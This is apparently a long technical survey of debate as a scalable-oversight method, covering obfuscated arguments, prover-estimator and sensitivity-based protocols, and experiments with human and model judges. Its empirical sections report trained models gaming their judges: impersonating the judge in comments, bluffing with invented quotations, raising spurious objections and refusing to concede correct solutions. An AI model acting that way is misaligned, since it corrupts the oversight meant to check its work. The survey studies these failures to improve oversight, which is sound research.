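An obfuscated argument defeats an honest opponent because the opponent has to find a false step that nobody can feasibly locate. Researchers have since designed debates that make the opponent's task easier. Each design also requires more of the proposer, who can therefore no longer defend some true claims.

### Writing out the whole argument

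In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) gave the first rules for limiting obfuscated arguments when debaters have limited computing power. In the simplest version, the proposer writes out every step of its argument in enough detail for a person to check. The opponent then picks one step, and a human judges only that step.

Suppose the case for subroutine B takes 10,000 steps. An opponent that can predict human judgements reads them all and finds the false one. This takes about as much work as writing the steps did. The human judges only that step, however many there are. The honest side wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

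People don't always agree, so another version lets the proposer state probabilities. In the paper's example, a proposer reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn and leaves out a study because it judges the methods flawed. It must say how likely a person is to agree, for instance 75%. If the opponent disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

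Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument. The guarantee therefore requires that a small change in the human answers changes the final result by at most K times as much. The number of human answers required grows with K². For a 10,000-step argument, K must be well below 100 for debate to take less human effort than asking people about every step.

The main drawback is the full transcript. A proposer recommending B would have to document how every part of B works, including whatever it depends on. The proposer may know that B is sound without being able to write an argument short enough for a person to check. The original form of debate avoided this by expanding only the disputed part of the argument, but that also made obfuscation possible.

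### How little the judge has to read

The judge's time is not the main obstacle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of a debate the judge must read to reach the right verdict. Suppose the dispute is about the output of a circuit built from simple logic gates. The proposer writes down the value of every gate, and the opponent names one whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's location, its claimed value and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes

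log₂ s + 3

bits, which is 23 for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

The same trick can be applied to the judge's reasoning. Instead of reading a long debate, the judge can have the proposer write out that reasoning and the opponent point to one mistake in it. As a result, for any problem in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. In the paper's example, the judge reads about 20 bits for an input of a million bits. No method can do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the input, because a judge that reads only ℓ bits can choose among at most 2^ℓ positions to read.

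This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who always know which gate is wrong. The paper leaves open what happens when their computing power is limited, which is when obfuscated arguments become a problem.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the proposer splits its claim into sub-claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The estimator doesn't have to say which step is wrong. The proposer then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's figure is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this process with that sub-claim until they reach one that a human can judge.

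Suppose the proposer splits a false claim about B into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. An honest estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. In a simplified version with one round, the proposer picks a sub-claim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the sub-claim is true, and the proposer wins 10 points, the size of the estimator's error. Otherwise it is false, and the proposer loses 90. Its average gain is

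0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0.

The proposer gains nothing from the obfuscated argument, even though the estimator never found the flaw. Under the older rules, the opponent would have had to guess which sub-claim to attack, and the proposer would have won nine debates in ten.

The proposer can gain an advantage only if it has information about the estimator's errors. The estimator is therefore safe if no test the proposer can carry out would, on average, distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth.

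Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that such an estimator exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the proposer. The proof starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. As long as the proposer has a test that separates these probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them to reduce the difference. A known theorem about such gradual corrections limits how many are needed.

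Nobody could use this procedure to build an estimator, because each adjustment requires the true answers, so the proof relies on training to find a good one. The estimator's size may also grow in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so each split must produce only a few sub-claims.

In the full protocol, the estimator's probabilities must also be consistent with each other. If it gives the main claim a 10% chance of being true, but its probabilities for the sub-claims imply 90%, a proposer that said 10% was too low gains points. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so a proposer that has told the truth throughout recovers its earlier losses when the estimator finally contradicts itself or the human judge.

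### Why the argument has to be stable

Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs all ten. A dishonest estimator can still give each a 90% chance and insist that exactly one is false, so the conclusion must be wrong. An honest proposer says that one of the figures is too low and wins 10 points. It would average zero if it were lying, but this advantage from honesty shrinks as the argument gets deeper. After six rounds of ten sub-claims, the advantage is about a millionth of the final stakes, no better than picking sub-claims at random.

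The protocol therefore needs stable arguments, in which small errors about the sub-claims make only a small difference to the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. When the conclusion needs all ten sub-claims, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. When two-thirds of studies support a drug and a simple majority would be enough, ρ is 4.

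A proposer that has only unstable arguments will lose on average even when it is right. It needs a stable argument and must be able to answer every sub-claim in it.

If training meets these conditions on nearly all questions, a proposer that plays to win will answer nearly all of them correctly. But the guarantee is an average over questions, so it doesn't protect the verifier on any particular one. It also depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the proposer commits to a strategy and the estimator responds with the probabilities best suited to it. If the proposer learns a new way of arguing, the estimator may need new probabilities.

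The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given others. The revised version of July 2026 uses each sub-claim's overall probability instead. The three researchers who found and fixed the error are now among the paper's authors.

### A dispute over how much this solves

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the protocol for the Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes, who had worked on the OpenAI debates, commented that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, which includes the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", a bit misleading.

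Barnes argued that a verifier could always avoid accepting false claims by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was to avoid rejecting honest arguments too, which is a problem of completeness. The stability condition excludes any argument whose steps must all be right, including many proofs. Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the examples that she and Christiano gave in 2020.

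Jacob Pfau, another researcher working on debate, asked Barnes why she wasn't more impressed. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, but that the result should still be significant news to most people who had thought about the problem. He also asked whether she doubted that the estimator in the proof was efficient enough to be useful. Irving agreed with Barnes's original comment. The 2026 revision kept the title, though the claim in its abstract is only to "mitigate" the problem.

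Barnes is right that the protocol gives an honest proposer no new way to defend a fragile argument. But it is better than a rule to ignore any argument that might be obfuscated, because the verifier doesn't have to recognise obfuscation. Under the scoring, proposers gain nothing from obfuscated arguments and can still succeed with stable ones. How useful the protocol is depends on how many true claims have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

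Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that, under the original definition of stability, stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the most basic claims. The verifier then needs reason to believe the evidence is independent. Ten teams might each report that B passed a load test, but their reports would share a flaw if all ten used a simulator that never sends two requests at once.

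Barnes also suggested that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. It might also be possible to design a protocol that accepts a long, fragile argument if the debaters understand it well enough to find an error quickly. Debaters who understand the mathematics of primality tests can quickly find an error in a proposed lemma about one, but they can't tell which range of numbers contains a factor of a large composite number.

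The commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens if the proposer knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. In the example with ten sub-claims, the proposer could pick a true one every time and win 10 points. Irving replied that the protocol assumes debaters with similar knowledge and computing power. He expected a stronger or very different proposer to find arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against. The protocol therefore addresses flaws that neither side can locate, but doesn't remove the advantage of a proposer with greater search power.

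### Rejecting arguments that one error could overturn

Li and colleagues kept the stability requirement but removed the probabilities. In their protocol, the proposer splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The opponent can win immediately by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, the opponent picks one sub-claim for the proposer to split in turn, and a human judges the sub-claim they reach at the end.

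Their example is the claim discussed earlier, which counts as true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it. If the claim is false but the proposer says that two-thirds of the papers meet this condition, checking a random paper from that two-thirds finds an error with probability 1/4. If the proposer says that only 50 of 99 papers meet it, the opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive.

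The protocol measures sensitivity by giving each sub-claim a weight. Any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and the sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this for the whole argument. Mathematicians call it fractional block sensitivity. If 66 of 99 papers support the claim, it takes 17 errors to overturn it, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. An opponent that picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights will pick a false one with a probability of at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. For the 99 papers, this gives:

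| Papers said to support the claim | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Chance that one check finds an error, if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | at least 51% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | at least 39% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | at least 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |

The designer sets a limit, ρ, before the debate. With a limit of 5, the opponent can defeat the arguments in the last two rows without checking any papers, even if all 50 are correct. An honest proposer therefore loses unless it finds a sturdier argument.

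Deciding whether a paper is correct may require splitting its claims further, over several rounds. If there are d rounds, each with a sensitivity of at most ρ, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With a sensitivity of 4 and five rounds, that probability is at least one in 1,024, so the verifier needs about 3,070 debates for a 95% chance of exposing the claim. That is a lot of debates, but far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion lowest-level sub-claims that would result from splitting every claim into 99 parts in each round.

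Li and colleagues' protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. These guarantees hold for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both sides, so neither can do better by lying, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

The opponent's job is also much easier, because it needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims but not whether any of them is true. An opponent that knows which sub-claim is false can pick that one, but the guarantee holds even if it knows nothing about the subject and picks at random. Search power therefore matters much less than in other debates.

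If the opponent only chooses at random, the verifier might not need an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate relies on two equally able AI models, at least one of them truthful. They show that a single proposer is enough when a computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. In one version, the number of human judgements the verifier needs is proportional to 1/ε. They suggest making a task robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

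Their robustness condition is closely related to low sensitivity. But their method needs a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let the proposer work out its argument during the debate.

### Why better rules won't remove the need for checks

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better than theirs if human judgement is a black box. That is, the debaters and the verifier can ask what a person would conclude about a question, but can't examine how the person reaches that conclusion. In the worst case, the answers to other questions give no information about the one that matters.

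The proof considers a checker that sees the whole tree of sub-claims and has an honest opponent's help. Suppose the checker asks for m human judgements and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Reversing some set of judgements would then overturn the conclusion, but the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any judgement in that set. After the reversal, the checker would usually see no difference and give the same verdict, which would now be wrong.

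A checker that is right at least 95% of the time therefore needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d judgements. With a sensitivity of ρ = 4 and d = 5 rounds, that is about 920. The protocol's 3,070 is higher, but as ρ and d increase, both numbers grow at a similar rate.

Knowing something about how the judgements work would help the verifier. Chen, Kalai and Xi showed that the verifier needs only one answer if a low-degree polynomial, a fairly simple kind of formula, gives all the answers. This might work for a database, which a standard method can convert into such a polynomial. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could convert human judgement this way, because that would be like reading the code that produces it.

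The judge's mistakes may also do more damage than these results suggest. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that earlier analyses took the judge's behaviour as known, whereas real debaters have to learn it from verdicts. They constructed problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes in total with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to d × k if the judge gets k debates wrong. If d is 10 and the judge gets 1% of 10,000 debates wrong, the learner could make on the order of 1,000 mistakes instead of ten. They also found problems that opposed debaters never learn to solve but cooperating debaters learn after a few mistakes. All these cases were specially constructed, so they show what could go wrong in training but not how often it does.

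### Claiming that nothing defeats the proposal

These results have a consequence for omitted defeaters. It is an inference from the definition of sensitivity, not a theorem in any of these papers. To show that it has left nothing out, a proposer would have to defend a claim such as "none of these N considerations defeats the proposal". This is true only if each of N sub-claims is true, for example that simultaneous requests don't defeat it and that the extra memory B uses doesn't either. A single error is enough to overturn the claim, so every sub-claim needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is N. (Li and colleagues give the same figure for any claim that needs all of its N parts.)

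If exactly one of the 200 considerations about B is a defeater, a random check finds it with probability 1/200. With a limit of 5, the opponent can object to the claim and win whether or not B has a defeater, so the protocol avoids approving a bad subroutine but also can't approve a good one.

The proposer can't avoid this problem by arranging the considerations differently. If it sorts them into ten groups of 20, the sensitivity is 10 in the first round and 20 in the next, and a random check still has only a 1/10 × 1/20, or 1/200, chance of reaching the defeater. Repeating the tests of each consideration makes the individual answers more reliable but doesn't raise that chance.

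The opposite claim is much easier to defend. An opponent that knows about the failure can claim that at least one of the 200 considerations defeats the proposal, and name simultaneous requests as the one that does. Only an error about simultaneous requests could overturn this claim, so that sub-claim gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. The sensitivity is therefore 1, however many considerations there are. The verifier can confirm the claim by sending two requests at once.

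An opponent that doesn't know about the failure has to search for it. If it can easily check each of 200 listed considerations, it can check them all, as the opponent does in doubly-efficient debate. But it can't try 2^128 request codes, and checking a list never covers a consideration that isn't on it.

The proposer can still make a stable argument for a weaker claim about how often B fails. Suppose the verifier divides a log of real requests into 10,000 one-second windows and will adopt B if it fails in at most 5% of them. If the proposer says that B fails in none, B is unacceptable only if the proposer is wrong about at least 501 windows. The sensitivity is 10,000/501, or about 20, so one random check exposes an unacceptable B at least 5% of the time. If the verifier can't tolerate even one failure, the sensitivity is 10,000.

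## What have experiments with human and AI judges found?

The theory of debate assumes that debaters argue well and that judges make few mistakes. Researchers test these assumptions by holding debates about questions whose answers they know. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer before the same judge.

These experiments can measure whether the judge got the right answer, whether the opponent raised what the first side left out, and whether training against an opponent changed the proposer. Success on one measure doesn't imply success on the others. Suppose the verifiers in two experiments each judge 100 proposals, 50 of which have a defeater, and accept each proposal unless the opponent convinces them to reject it. In the first experiment, the opponent raises the defeater in 30 of the 50 cases and the verifier always believes it.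 In the second, the opponent raises it in all 50 cases but the verifier believes it in only 30. Both verifiers decide 80 cases correctly, but the first needs an opponent that is better at finding defeaters, while the second needs to get better at checking objections.

### Judges who had not read the story

Many of the early experiments hid evidence from the judge. Julian Michael described the usual design in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. In debate, two experts read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees only their arguments and the quotations they choose, which the system marks as genuine. Consultancy uses one expert, who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend.

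Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that judges did better with two opposing human experts than with one. They traced many of the errors judges made with a single human expert to experts who had obscured the relevant evidence. This is close to our problem, because a lone expert can leave out the sentence that matters while quoting only true ones. An opponent who has read the same story can quote the missing sentence. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help in the same way.

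Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters and found that making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see all the material, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

So part of the early success came from debaters bringing evidence to a judge who lacked it. That is encouraging for finding omitted defeaters, since the opponent's job is to bring missing evidence. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Both experts had the whole story, it was short enough to search, and the judge could trust every quotation. The opponent of subroutine B cannot be given a document that is certain to mention simultaneous requests.

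### A critic whose objections the judge checks

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) withheld only the correct answer from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The comparison condition had no critic, but the proposer still defended its own answer, so no model had to argue for an answer it had not chosen.

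The programming set had 976 problems and the puzzle set, ARC-AGI-2, had 120. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by averaging two F1 scores, one for recognising right solutions and one for recognising wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Task | Strong model and judge | Change in score with a critic, in points | Judge checked, without and with a critic |
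|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

The three large gains came mostly from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right solutions as before. On code, a good critic could give an input on which the program failed. Like "send two requests at once", this is an objection the judge can test without having thought of it.

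In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also stopped checking; with a critic present, gpt-oss-20B tended to summarise the disagreement instead of working through the program. An opponent can therefore make a verifier check less carefully, a risk that the economic models of disclosure leave out.

Speeches after the first critique made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate.

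With only five pairs, it is hard to say which property of the models matters. The gain for the first Qwen pair also halved, to 7.3 points, when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The researchers write in their paper that the judge's habit of checking predicts success better than its ability, but a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), describes the condition as a minimum level of judge ability. The two explanations are hard to separate because more capable judges may check more. Critic and judge also came from the same company in every pair. The discussion of the post raised the possibility that such critics miss the same errors as their judges, and the researchers planned to test critics from other model families.

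### The same debates before people and models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the judges had opinions before the debate began. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten subjects in science and technology. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to choose a false statement about how the US government regulated them. About half of the judges in each condition started with such a false general belief.

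Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Human judges recruited online chose a statement before and after reading one debate. Their accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, in a statistical test. Among people who heard a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This result is stronger evidence that judges improved after debate than that debate worked better than consultancy. The percentages correspond to 53 right answers from 92 people after debate and 39 from 80 after consultancy. A gap of nine percentage points between groups of this size could easily be luck. The debate group also started ten points lower, and a group that happens to start below 50% on a two-way choice will tend to move back towards 50% even if the arguments are useless.

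The language models started from a very different position:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The five larger models were more accurate than the people both before and after the debate, although the paper's title could suggest that people make better judges. These models probably knew many of the facts from training, which left little for debate to add.

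To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a true or false general belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, both statistically significant gains, while three other large models hardly changed. These results are still difficult to interpret because the models were told both to answer from an assigned point of view and to abandon it if the arguments were good enough. A model that held on to a false belief may therefore only have been following instructions.

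The human judges were right more often when they reported high confidence. In a pooled sample that included judges who went on to discuss the case in groups, 61% of answers given after the debate were right. Among answers given with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right, but these made up only 28% of the total. A verifier that can leave questions open could use judges' stated confidence to decide when to rely on a debate.

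Carro and colleagues also let panels of models discuss the debates. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a model that alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a model that alone held the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern, although it was not statistically significant with three judges. Adding more copies of one judge did not reliably help, as we would expect if copies share their mistakes.

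### Speaking second and believing what you say

Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a debater who defends a false answer may believe it, and so may not be lying. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate lying from defending a false answer. They asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions several times in different words, kept the 145 that each model answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

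All four models won more often when they defended what they believed. The researchers took this as support for Irving's premise, but the judge was also a language model and may have shared the debaters' opinions. It chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was debating. A judge that favours the answer most models prefer would make sincere debaters look persuasive even if it ignored their arguments. And because the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether sincerity led the judge towards the truth.

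The effect of speaking order is easier to interpret. In some debates, both sides wrote each round without seeing the other's latest statement. In others, one side went first and the other could reply within the same round, so the second speaker also had the last word. In these turn-taking debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. Speaking second gave no clear advantage when o3 debated the much less persuasive Gemini 2.0 Flash.

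In subroutine B, a verifier could therefore reject a sound proposal just because the critic spoke last. Having both sides write at the same time removes the advantage, but then neither can answer the other until the next round. If the parties still take turns, the verifier could run the debate once in each order and reach no verdict if the two results differ.

### Letting the experts change their minds

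In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a collaborative method called disagreement resolution. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and after each turn either could adopt the other's answer. A weak model then gave the final verdict.

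The table shows how often the judges were right, averaged over two judges and three sets of questions. The last row shows how often a judge would be right by always copying the more accurate expert.

| What the judge received | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| A debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
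| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better expert's answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

On average, the judges learned nothing useful from the debates. They scored much higher with debate than alone, but one of the two debated answers was always right, so picking one at random would have scored 50%. They did better with disagreement resolution, though still slightly worse overall than if they had always trusted Claude or Kimi. Only the second pair of experts did better together than its stronger member did alone.

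The procedure works mostly by taking the decision away from the judge. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases that Jiang and colleagues counted. When the experts agreed on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, the judge almost never noticed.

Two experts working together to find the truth could combine what they know and find a defeater that opposition leaves hidden, such as the earlier one that depends on two facts, each known to only one party. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason reliably, so their procedure doesn't replace an opponent when the proposer may be dishonest.

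### What training against an opponent changes

In the experiments so far, the models stayed the same and only the judge's information varied. Debate's inventors also wanted to use it for training, by rewarding a model whenever it convinces the judge. A model trained this way could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking.

Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, on questions about stories the judge had not read.

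Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate improves the proposer's own answers. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary method, the proposer wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The proposer's reward was the share of favourable votes, so six favourable votes gave 0.75. In the debate version, a critic could comment before the vote, and its reward was the remaining share, 0.25 in this example. One model learned both roles. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

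Without a critic, the proposer soon learned to cheat by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge's approval rose while the proposer's accuracy fell. With a critic, this behaviour did not become common, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

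The difference between the peaks was small. The proposer reached 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct answers. The critic therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important, because without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training. The debate version also learned more slowly, with a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch going to the proposer's solutions. Some of the cheating might therefore have been delayed instead of prevented. Against this, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held up, and delay would not explain the higher peak.

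An extra round, in which the proposer could reply to the critic, helped only when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic learned to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a reply added nothing. A reply can reinstate a sound proposal, as the queue did for B, but a judge that can check the objection itself has less need of the reply.

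Even with a normal judge, the critic became less honest during training. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early on, but by the end it rarely conceded, because it was rewarded only for rejections. When the critic could write as much as it liked, it won almost every debate by being long-winded, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. A word limit is a crude restraint, since some defeaters take more than 150 words to explain.

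The researchers also rewarded a critic for classifying fixed solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. Finding a fault and convincing a verifier of it are separate skills, and training the second depends on how well the verifier takes criticism into account.

Other training results are less favourable. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, also trained models on mathematics. Their proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of its problems before training, and think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, studied learning agents in prover-estimator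 debate, where the opponent assigns probabilities instead of locating the flaw. A theorem predicts honest play at equilibrium, but the agents did not settle on it in training. They exploited the estimator's weaknesses or fell into strategies that conveyed nothing.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than having no critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found that improving the critic as well as the proposer had no measurable benefit. But instead of training the proposer, they generated several answers and kept the one that did best with the judge. This gives the proposer much less chance than a long training run to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, which could explain the difference. That explanation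 would also fit the earlier argument that training against a fixed opponent favours flaws the opponent misses.

### Why the results conflict

Hidden evidence explains some of the disagreement. Debate helped most consistently when the debaters had read something the judge had not. But hidden evidence isn't necessary, because three of Elasky's five judges benefited even though they could see the whole problem. In those cases, the critic had found an inconsistency that the judge could have found but didn't.

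A weak judge has more to gain from help but is also easier to mislead. Kenton's weakened judge gained from an additional round, Elasky's weakest judge gained nothing, and Gemma lost 25 points in Carro's experiment. These cases suggest that the judge needs an opponent that knows more than it does, and enough ability to check what the opponent tells it. The judge needs less of that ability when an objection comes with a simple test.

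Whether debate appears to help a judge can depend on the baseline. Suppose an adviser gives the right answer 80% of the time when free to choose, and the judge always believes it. The judge is then right 80% of the time. If the experimenter instead assigns the adviser a side at random, the same judge is right only 50% of the time. A debate that produces 70% accuracy is 10 points worse than the first arrangement and 20 points better than the second. The story experiments used assigned sides, while Elasky and colleagues let the adviser defend its own answer, so their gains are harder to attribute to a weak baseline.

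Assigned sides could also harm debate if models argue badly for things they don't believe, but this can't fully explain debate's failures. In Jiang's debates, each expert defended an answer it had reached by itself, and the judges did no better than chance. Khan's debaters had assigned sides, and their judges improved. Assignment may affect the opponent's honesty more than the judge's accuracy. Elasky's critic could agree with a sound solution, whereas Kenton's critic lost points whenever it persuaded the judge to accept one.

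### Did the opponent raise what was missing?

None of the five main studies from 2025 and 2026 planted a known defeater, had the proposer leave it out, and counted how often the opponent raised it. Elasky and colleagues came closest, because they recorded whether the critic rejected wrong solutions. But a critic can reject a faulty program for the wrong reason, and a judge that agrees will still be marked correct. The other studies measured verdicts, persuasion or the proposer's accuracy.

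*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* makes omission explicit. The judge can't see the picture, and the agents choose which small sections of it to reveal. A lone agent can leave out sections that don't fit its description, but an opponent can reveal them. Each procedure reveals the same number of sections, so debate can't do better merely by showing more. Both agents see the whole picture, so the game tests whether an opponent will reveal a defeater, but not whether it can find one.

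The existing experiments also provide little evidence about the harder cases for debate. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters defended statements the researchers had assigned, so the results don't show how debate would perform if a proposer could choose the claims most likely to fool the judge. All five studies used questions short enough for a model to answer in one attempt, so they don't show how judges cope with a thousand-step argument whose flaw nobody can locate. In three of the studies, the two sides were usually copies of the same model, which gave them equal ability but the same blind spots.

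A direct test could use programs that pass their tests but have one known fault that the tests don't cover. The proposer would present only true reasons for adopting each program. An opponent that hadn't seen the fault would then have a fixed time to look for objections. The researchers would record whether it raised the real fault, whether the verifier believed it, and how often it objected to repaired copies of the same programs. Giving a neutral reviewer the same model and time would show whether rewarding the opponent for a rejection improves its search.
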